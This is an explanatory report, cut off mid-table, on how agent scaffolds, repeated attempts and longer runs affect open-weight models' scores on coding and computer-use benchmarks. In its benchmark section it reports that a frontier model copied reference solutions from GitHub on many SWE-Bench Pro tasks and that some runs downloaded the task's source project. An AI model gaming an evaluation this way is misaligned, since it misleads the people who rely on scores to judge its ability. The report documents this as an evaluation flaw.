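# How far open agent scaffolds and inference-time compute offset weaker open-weight models

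## Open-weight models, agent scaffolds and extra computing at run time

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its developer's service. The strongest models are closed, and open-weight models trail them by some months. But someone who downloads a weaker model can connect it to free software that lets it act on a computer, give it more time, or run it repeatedly and keep the best result. Researchers have measured how much each of these methods helps, though it is harder to determine whether they make up for a weaker model.

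*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight releases from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters here, because running a model takes only the weights. Licences also vary. Lambert lists GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, while companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement above a revenue threshold of $20 million.

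Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026, according to the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time. Amazon's Ergo led among American models. Other models that recur are Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and Mistral Large 4, a French model with a trillion parameters whose release Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

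These models are very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, and so a cluster of data-centre chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, is about a hundredth of the size and fits on a single large graphics card. It gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any model before it, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

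### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or press a button. To make it an agent, a programmer puts it inside a scaffold, which many authors call a "harness". This is software that gives the model tools, manages what it reads and sets the conditions for stopping. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness, and argue that the agent's quality comes from how the two interact.

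The scaffold runs the model in a loop. It first sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model returns text containing a proposed action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold extracts the command, executes it and adds the output as text to the record of the run. It then sends the record back, and the model proposes the next action. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the run hits a limit. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so it loses anything the scaffold drops from the record unless it looks the information up again.

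A task from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, shows the loop at work. The task concerns vuls, an open-source program that checks computers for software with known flaws, and the agent has to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. One detail of the instruction covers applications whose name is unreadable: the program should fall back on the name of the application's folder, without the ending ".app". Suppose the agent uses mini-swe-agent, a very small free scaffold whose only tool is the command line. A run could go as follows:

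1. The model proposes a search for existing code that deals with macOS. The scaffold runs it and returns a list of files and line numbers.
2. The model asks to print one of those files, and reads it.
3. It writes a command that edits the file and adds the new function.
4. It runs the project's own tests. The output reports an error in the new code, the model corrects it, and the tests pass on the second try.
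5. It issues the command that ends the run, and the scaffold saves the changes as a patch.

The grader then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs tests that the agent never saw. Agents can fail these tests because of a flaw in the task itself. One test, for example, feeds in an application at "Sample.app" with an unreadable name and expects the answer "Sample". In the benchmark's first version, the instruction did not mention the ending, so agents left it on and all of them failed. After engineers added the missing words, all five systems compared in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) solved the task.

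This loop does not depend on whose model it uses. Moonshot AI's page lists the commands for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on one's own machines with vLLM, a free program for serving models, and the server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. A scaffold written for a closed model can therefore often drive a downloaded one with little more than a change to the server address. This works even with a native scaffold, which a developer builds for its own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The Terminal-Bench team, for example, ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 inside Claude Code.

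### Three ways to improve an agent without retraining it

One way to offset a weaker model is to use a better scaffold, which changes the information the model receives and the actions it can take at each step without changing its weights. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and cuts off any command after 30 seconds, while the free scaffolds Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and agent software because the software can affect the result.

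Another way to use extra computing at run time is to make more attempts at each task. An attempt is one complete run of an agent at a task (papers also say "rollout" or "trajectory"). Because models choose their words partly at random, two attempts at the same task can end differently. Researchers report pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, and best@k, the share solved by the one attempt that a verifier picks from the k. A verifier is a program or model that judges attempts without seeing the hidden answer. Best@k cannot exceed pass@k, and if the verifier picks at random, best@k is on average no better than the score from a single attempt.

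If an agent solves a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 on every task, pass@5 is 83%. If the agent instead solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 30%, but pass@5 is only 49%. The benefit of repeated attempts therefore depends on how success rates vary across tasks, as well as on their average.

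The remaining way to use extra computing is to let one attempt run longer. Models read and write text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how many an agent may read and write on one task. Evaluators also limit the time or number of steps. Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write out before acting. Token use varies a good deal. Terminal-Bench recorded 21.6 billion tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 across one leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for the stronger Claude Opus 5.

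Repeated attempts and longer runs both use more inference-time compute, which is the computing used while a model works on a task rather than during training. A new scaffold may also use more, so a fair comparison of scaffolds has to state how much compute each one uses. Elicitation is the broader term for deliberate efforts to get the most out of a trained model, using one or more of these methods.

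### The benchmarks and their present condition

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. It is contaminated when a model's training data included its answers. Several agent benchmarks have one or both of these problems.

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project. The agent has to change the code so that it passes the tests from the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness. Leading systems have saturated it, and Dan and colleagues add that it became hard to rule out contamination of its older issues. But most of the older studies of scaffolds and repeated attempts used it.

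SWE-Bench Pro is the intended successor, with 731 public tasks that often require changes to several files. One frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub, where the projects are hosted, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the evaluators blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those 351. For V2, Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642, and blocked network access during runs. The cleaned set is already close to saturation, with a top score of 99.4%, although scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks still range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

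Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on varied command-line tasks, has changed quickly. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 with 89 tasks, on which leading agents scored under 65%. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team fixed 28 of the tasks for version 2.1, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Version 3.0 replaced these with 74 harder tasks, on which the best score was about 34%. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because they were saturated, and gave agents eight hours per remaining task. Agents still have room to improve on version 4.0, where the best score in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is 66.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5, just ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7%.

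XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* tests computer use with 369 tasks that an agent must complete in ordinary applications on a virtual desktop. The lab repaired the tasks in July 2025 and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The top score in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) stood at 90.2% in August, and Epoch AI rates the benchmark's contamination risk as medium. The tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, the median is 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but finishes only 20.6% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Its average score on OSWorld 2.0 is 54.8% when partial progress counts.

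Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere released GAIA in 2023. It is a set of 466 questions with short factual answers that an assistant has to find by browsing, reading files and calculating. They published the answers to about a third of the questions for development use, so scores on that part could be affected by contamination. Simulated cyber ranges test security skills on a network of virtual machines that stands in for an organisation's computers. Evaluators count how many stages of a long exercise an agent completes within a token budget.

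A gain on a benchmark is harder to interpret when some models already score near the maximum. Suppose a new scaffold lets each model solve half the tasks it previously failed. A model that scored 60% rises to 80%, while one that scored 96% rises to 98%. The weaker model gains ten times as many percentage points, although the scaffold fixed the same share of failures for both. Anyone who claims that weak models benefit most has to rule out this effect first.

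Benchmark saturation also hides differences between models. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 score close together on SWE-Bench Pro V2, at 97.5% and 99.4%, but they score 7.1% and 30.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer set of 70 research workflows. On the latter, both ran in Claude Code, which is native to Opus but not to Kimi, so the scaffold may explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

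Contamination and leaks also matter because extra attempts and longer runs give an agent more chances to find a published answer. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs with open network access contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project that the task came from. Repairs to a benchmark also change scores. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on 2.0, a difference that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better scaffold, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

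### Capability lag and the question of equal help

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka measures it from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public, and finds a lag of roughly two to six months for several flagship releases. The effective lag is the same interval measured with scaffolds and inference-time compute included, and with the setup on each side stated.

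Most of the disagreement is about that last condition. In an invented example, a closed model scores 60% in January with a plain scaffold. In June, an open-weight model scores 50% with the same scaffold, and 60% with a better scaffold and five attempts. With that help, the open-weight model has matched the closed model's January score after five months. But the closed model might have scored 70% in January if it had also had the better scaffold and five attempts, and the open-weight model has not matched that.

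Whether the closed model should get the same scaffolding and extra computing as the open-weight model depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out when a particular ability that a closed model showed at launch becomes available to anyone with a computer, evaluators should help only the open-weight model, because later improvements to the closed model don't change the ability being matched. To find out who is ahead, for instance whether defenders with closed models can outpace attackers with open ones, they have to help both. Published comparisons often fit neither case. In the main results of Dan and colleagues, most Claude and GPT models ran in their native scaffolds and the open-weight models ran in mini-swe-agent, so the closed side already had some tailored help.

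The one-sided comparison matters most for agents on private hardware. A closed model's provider handles every request and can refuse it, record it or suspend the account. No provider can do this when a user runs downloaded weights on their own machines with a free scaffold. The weights cannot by themselves reveal anything to their creators, as Lambert pointed out in a passage quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Both a hospital with confidential records and a criminal may want this privacy. Developers can still act before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). After release, no provider can see how much a user has improved the model's remaining hacking skills.

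Hardware limits how much extra computing a private user can add at run time. A user without a cluster can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but then the host handles the requests. Models with under a billion parameters, far below the frontier, make up 83% of Hugging Face downloads for which the size is known, and those with over 100 billion make up 1%, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Download counts are a poor guide to serious use, since one download can serve thousands of people. Still, many private users will have a small model and a fixed number of machine-hours, and every extra attempt or longer run uses some of those hours.

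## The parts of a scaffold and what each adds

Guo and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state and verification. Builders usually think in terms of more concrete parts, which they can add, remove or replace.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Weakness it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | A command from the model | A result in readable form | Clumsy commands, very long output | Too many tools, or tools that waste steps |
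| Context management | The full record of the run | A version that fits the model's limit | Little room, poor use of long text | It drops a detail that matters later |
| Planning prompt | The task | Advice on how to proceed | Acting too soon | The model ignores it or gains nothing |
| Helper agents | A piece of the task | A short report or some code | An overcrowded record | The pieces depend on each other |
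| Self-checking | A draft solution | Test results | Mistakes in the draft | The test repeats the mistake |
| Error recovery | An error or a sign of stalling | A warning, a retry or a block | Repeating what failed | Nothing detects the error, or it is permanent |
| Stopping rule | Step count, test result or the model's signal | The final answer | Quitting early, never finishing | It ends a run that needed more steps |

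Researchers measure what a part contributes by ablation, which means removing the part, keeping everything else fixed and rerunning the evaluation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the prompt or the token budget also changes, the difference in scores no longer isolates the part's effect. Task outcomes also vary by chance from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three scaffolds and found that swapping the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. If an agent solves two fewer tasks out of fifty in an ablation, the drop may therefore be due to chance.

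### Tools and their output

According to Guo and colleagues, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the first experimental evidence that the tool interface matters. Models in 2024 struggled to edit files through an ordinary command line, which gives no feedback when an edit is invalid. *SWE-agent* gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands instead. A search returned at most 50 results, a viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor discarded any change that a syntax checker flagged. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the model solved 18.0% of tasks with these commands and 11.0% with the command line alone.

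They then varied the commands one at a time. The score fell to 10.3% without the editor and to 12.7% when the file viewer showed whole files rather than 100 lines. Removing the search commands lowered the score by only 2.3 points, but replacing them with a tool that displayed matches one by one lowered it by 6.0, because the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget.

These effects are not additive. Removing the editor lowered the score by 7.7 points, more than the 7.0 points that the whole interface added over the command line. The other commands presumably depended on the editor and were of little use, or even a distraction, without it.

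Newer models need much less of this help. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs in mini-swe-agent, which provides only a command line. In those runs, Kimi K2 Thinking, an older open-weight model from Moonshot AI, solved 63.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Verified contains different tasks from Lite, so the comparison is rough, but the command line is clearly no longer the obstacle it was for GPT-4 Turbo. Extra tools can even reduce success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the software company Vercel that an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from 15 to 2.

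### Fitting the record into the window

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run can fill it. Most of that text is tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of an average SWE-agent turn. A scaffold can replace old output with a short placeholder or have a model summarise the earlier steps.

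Lindenbauer and colleagues compared both methods with keeping the full history. For the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-bench Verified, placeholders cut the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, and the solve rate went from 53.4% to 54.8%. Summaries cost $0.64 and reached 53.8%. Neither change in the solve rate was significant, so placeholders, the simpler method, were enough. But with the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, shortening the history lowered the solve rate from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders and to 31.4% with summaries.

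Those models had windows of 122,000 tokens or more, so shortening mostly saved money. Shortening matters more in a small window, which a private user may have to accept because a longer context uses more graphics card memory. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this case by running open-weight models on each task under two configurations of a scaffold called Yuj. In the control configuration, the model saw the whole conversation, and the run ended when the window was full.

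The other configuration starts shortening old tool results when the conversation fills half the context window. It keeps the four newest results whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubles. A simple program also checks for signs of stalling, such as repeated failing commands or rereading without editing, and prompts the model to change its approach. Other rules correct or block a few predictable command mistakes. None of this requires an extra model call.

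The scaffold applied these rules in one run on Django, a framework for building websites. When the model repeated a request from seven turns earlier without having edited any code, the scaffold sent it a message to stop repeating itself. At turn 60, as the context window was filling up, the scaffold shortened an old result from 26,684 characters to 512.

The table gives the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough for a single graphics card when compressed, solved completely.

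| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Tasks | Control | With shortening and stall handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |

On Verified, the control solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and the changes to the scaffold recovered 29 of them. With a large window, the changes made no difference, so a user with enough memory would gain more from a larger window than from these changes. FeatureBench, which asks agents to add features to existing software, is a partial exception. Even with the largest window, the changes raised the average share of required tests passed from 23.9% to 30.7%, although the agent completed only 5 of 183 tasks with or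 without them.

Lewis then applied the same settings to three other open-weight models in the smallest window. Devstral went from solving 22 tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Nemotron's increase could be due to chance.

These gains are real, but the comparison overstates the benefit of the new rules. The control stopped when its context window was full, while the other configuration could continue. On Verified, the latter used 6,517 model turns instead of 3,280 and took 4.6 hours instead of 1.3, so some of the improvement comes from extra computing. A control that summarised old steps would have been harder to beat. Lewis also changed the shortening, the stall handling and the command rules together, so it is impossible to tell from the study how much each contributed.

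Keeping too much context can be about as harmful as keeping too little. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that keeps a few recent screenshots. On 93 multi-application tasks, its score fell by 6.6 percentage points when it kept only the latest screenshot and by 5.5 when it kept them all, though each version ran only once. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) found that a model given extracts from the relevant files solved at least as many issues as when given whole files, with about a third of the tokens or fewer. But the experimenters had told the model where the necessary changes were, and finding them is often a large part of the work.

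Some scaffolds also store notes outside the conversation and supply them again later. This memory seems mainly to save effort. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) reports that when an agent's stored observations were hidden from it, the number of tasks on which it kept looking up things it already knew rose from 14 to 48. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for open-weight agents that reproduced a published model of how a drug moves through the body. The agents were about as accurate without their notes, but they took 60.9 minutes instead of 39.7.

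### Planning prompts and helper agents

A planning prompt is the easiest part to change. It may tell the model to think before each command, show it a worked example, or ask it to find out whether the task is possible. The measured effects are small and could be due to chance. SWE-agent lost 1.7 points, or five tasks out of 300, without its worked example. The computer-use agent lost three tasks out of 50 when it no longer probed the situation before acting, and those 50 included many of the benchmark's impossible tasks.

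Helper agents, or subagents, change more. The main agent hands part of the task to a second agent, which works in its own context window and returns a short result. This keeps long searches and failed commands out of the main agent's context. Zhang and colleagues report that a search helper called WarpGrep raised several models' SWE-Bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, with the rest of the setup unchanged. This reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only because their scores were already close. The figures come from a leaderboard run by the company Morph.

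A code index built in advance, from which an agent retrieves relevant passages directly, can work better than a search helper. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Aktas, 2026), the agent answered 65.2% of questions about a codebase correctly with the index and 46.2% with the helper, and each correct answer cost less than half as much with the index. This is consistent with the WarpGrep result, which compares having a search helper with not having one. Aktas's agents only answered questions, while an agent that edits code would also have to keep its index up to date.

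For tasks other than search, the benefit of using several agents depends on how easily the work divides. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, tried three general methods of dividing work among up to four agents. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone, but 67.5% to 71.5% with these methods. On everyday assistant tasks, two of the methods raised its score from 53.6 to 59.9 and 65.9, and the third slightly lowered it. All three methods also lowered the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Terminal-Bench.

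Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps depend on each other. In command-line work, a step often relies on many earlier ones, so a helper without the full record lacks information it needs. When a single result connects two halves of a task, a helper can take on one half without missing much. Their method tries to delegate only in such cases. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks and 75.5% on Terminal-Bench, close to its score when working alone.

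Helpers may also matter less as models improve. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building whole programs. Teams had a smaller advantage with GPT-6.1 Sol than with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, because single agents using the newer model checked their own work more. Teams helped most when a single agent stopped checking too early or kept editing without much improvement. If weaker open-weight models share these problems, they may still gain from helpers on tasks that divide well, but this experiment used only closed models.

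### Self-checking by running tests

Running a program can reveal mistakes that a model would miss when rereading its code. But the official tests are hidden, so the agent often has to write its own, and its misunderstandings can end up in both the code and the test. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks the empty list may repair and test only the ordinary case, then conclude that it has finished.

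To reduce this problem, Tao and colleagues split the work between two agents, both using the open-weight Qwen-3.5-35B. One agent writes a test from the bug report without seeing any attempted repair. The scaffold accepts the test only if the unrepaired code fails it, and then locks it. The other agent repairs the code and can revise its repair up to five times if the test still fails. Tao and colleagues kept the repairing agent the same and changed only the source of the tests.

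| Source of the tests | Share of SWE-bench Verified solved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B itself | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger closed model | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% |

The weaker model's own tests made its results worse. Only 22.2% of them both failed on the broken code and passed on the correct repair, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A wrong test can make the agent abandon a good repair for one that passes the test. Even the hidden tests added only 8.2 points, because the model could not always fix the faults they exposed.

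A private user may not need a closed model to write the tests. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote valid tests for 73.4% of tasks, though Tao and colleagues did not try those tests in the repair loop. They trained Qwen to write better tests, which brought the solve rate to 64.1%, and to 72.6% when they also trained the repairing agent. The last figure shows what the design can achieve, but much of it comes from retraining the model rather than from the scaffold.

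Better tests do not always help much either. With its own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro tasks tend to require several behaviours, and a test written for one can miss the others.

Telling a model to write tests, or not to, seems to change how much computation it uses more than how many tasks it solves. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, which rarely wrote any, to write test files. It solved 359 of 500 tasks with or without that instruction, although 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and another 27 from solved to unsolved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it read 49% fewer tokens and solved 304 tasks instead of 317. The drop in solved tasks was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. A user with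 limited machine-hours might accept that risk and use the saved computation for more attempts, though tests can also help to choose the best attempt.

### The arithmetic of error recovery

Small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%.

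Now suppose the agent notices 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988. The chance of completing all 40 steps rises to 0.988^40, or about 62%.

The agent completes the task 35% of the time when it notices half of its errors, and 90% of the time when it notices all of them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from catching the last errors, which are probably the hardest to notice.

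The same calculation shows how far recovery could offset a weaker model. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 40 steps 1.5% of the time, or 32% if it notices and retries 80% of its errors. That is higher than the 95% model's rate without recovery, but far below its rate with recovery.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, the agent can undo every error, a retry is as likely to succeed as the original step, and the agent never "corrects" a step that was right. Real tasks violate all these assumptions to some degree.

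*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against independence. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded each stage, but the agents never learned the results. The agents' new code passed its tests 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap remained large between agents at the same stage of the same task, so differences in task difficulty do not fully explain it.

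In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents also never noticed the earlier error. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it, so detection was the larger problem. The 94.9% figure can't be used directly in the calculation above, because it leaves out errors that agents caught and fixed while still working on a stage. But if an agent noticed only 5% of its errors, recovery would raise the 40-step success rate from 13% to 14%.

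Strong models missed their own earlier errors about as often as weaker ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed its earlier error in 95.2% of such stages, compared with 94.5% for the open-weight GLM-5.3 and 98.2% for Kimi K3. Opus did better overall because it made fewer errors. In Claude Code, it passed 83.6% of first stages, while GLM-5.3 passed 64.4% and Kimi K3 56.2%.

The agents' own tests didn't solve the problem either. When the last test passed, the stage was correct 52.7% of the time, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the last test failed, agents usually dismissed the failure as unrelated to their changes or as predating them, but they had checked in only 7% of those cases whether the test already failed before they began.

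A scaffold can detect some errors without relying on the model's judgement. Lewis's program does this for repeated commands, though it can't detect code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. If the agent cannot undo an action, the scaffold has to check it before it runs. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, removing a check that blocked certain actions before they ran led to fatal failures on 16 tasks where the full system had avoided them. On 12 of these, the agent failed at the action that the check had flagged.

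### When to stop, and when a scaffold makes things worse

A scaffold can end a run when the model signals that it is done, when a test passes, or when the run reaches a fixed limit. Each rule can go wrong. Models may report success too early, and Tao and colleagues' scaffold submits the code as soon as the locked test passes, even if the test is mistaken. A limit on steps prevents endless runs but can cut off a useful one.

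In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) found that a scaffold greatly lowered scores on one task. The model had to write a missing method, a short piece of code, for a file in Django. Without a scaffold, it received the rest of the file and a description of the method, and answered once. In the SWE-agent scaffold, it received the description and the file's location, had to open the file itself, and had ten steps before the scaffold submitted the file as it stood.

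| Model | No scaffold | Scaffold, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |

The SWE-agent-LM models are Qwen models retrained on records of agents at work. The retraining helped them in the scaffold, but the larger model still did much better without the scaffold. Stopping after ten steps caused most of that loss, since the model reached 63.5% in the scaffold when allowed 75 steps. The remaining gap of three points is about 11 of 359 tasks and may be chance. The smaller retrained model did better in the scaffold because, outside it, the model often wrapped its answers in the format it had learned for agent work, which the grader could not parse.

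The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop, because the model without a scaffold received the file without having to search for it. But users often know which file needs changing. For a short task of that kind, they can give a small model the file so that it does not use steps on a search it may not complete.

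## How much a score changes when the same model runs in a different scaffold

Users normally install a whole scaffold rather than choosing its parts. When researchers keep the model fixed and swap the scaffold, the score changes by a point or two in some studies and by more than 20 points in others, and in one case it rises from 19.3% to 71.2%. Most of the largest gaps come from scaffolds in which the model often could not act, or could not submit its work in a form the grader accepted. Among scaffolds that work with a given model, scores usually differ by about ten points or less, and some of that difference is due to chance.

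### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The table gives the share of tasks solved. The last column comes from unrounded scores.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
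| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

GLM-5.3's scores differed little between scaffolds, and the differences could all be chance. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode, a gap too large to be chance. Kimi K3 also did better in OpenCode than in Pi, but the difference only just reached significance, in one of nine comparisons.

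Kimi K3's scores may be too close to the maximum to show the scaffold's full effect. It failed 4.0% of tasks in Pi and 2.3% in OpenCode, while Inkling failed 15.9% and 8.4%. Both models failed somewhat less than twice as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode.

Liu and Han compared scaffold swaps with reruns on tasks with more room for improvement. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold and rerunning the same one each changed a median of 13% of outcomes, while switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model.

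Averaged over four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-swe-agent sends about 800. Claude Opus 5.5 did not clearly benefit from its native scaffold. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The repeated runs also show that a single run can easily mislead. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

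Liu and Han found two larger differences. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in either of the other two scaffolds. Much of this gap seems to come from how the scaffolds handle a reply that reaches the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is just short of statistical significance.

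The other large difference favoured OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-swe-agent solved 21 and 20. The lead averaged 14 percentage points, but it was the most extreme result from many comparisons on a small set of tasks, and it shrank to under 2 points on the larger set.

DeepSeek (2026) tested the same model in eight configurations, with eight attempts per task on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and three on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

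| Configuration | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The model worked in all eight configurations, which DeepSeek attributes to training on many tool formats. But its DeepSWE scores varied by 8.7 points, enough to change its rank against Kimi K3. DeepSeek's comparison with other models uses the 74.2% from mini-swe-agent, which puts it ahead of Kimi K3 at 67.5%. In OpenCode, which came last on DeepSWE, it would have been behind. OpenCode led on Liu and Han's hard tasks with this model. The two simplest configurations did best on both benchmarks, another case in which extra features did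 not help.

### The effect on cost

Scaffolds that reach similar scores can use very different amounts of compute. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared the free scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
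|---|---|---|---|---|
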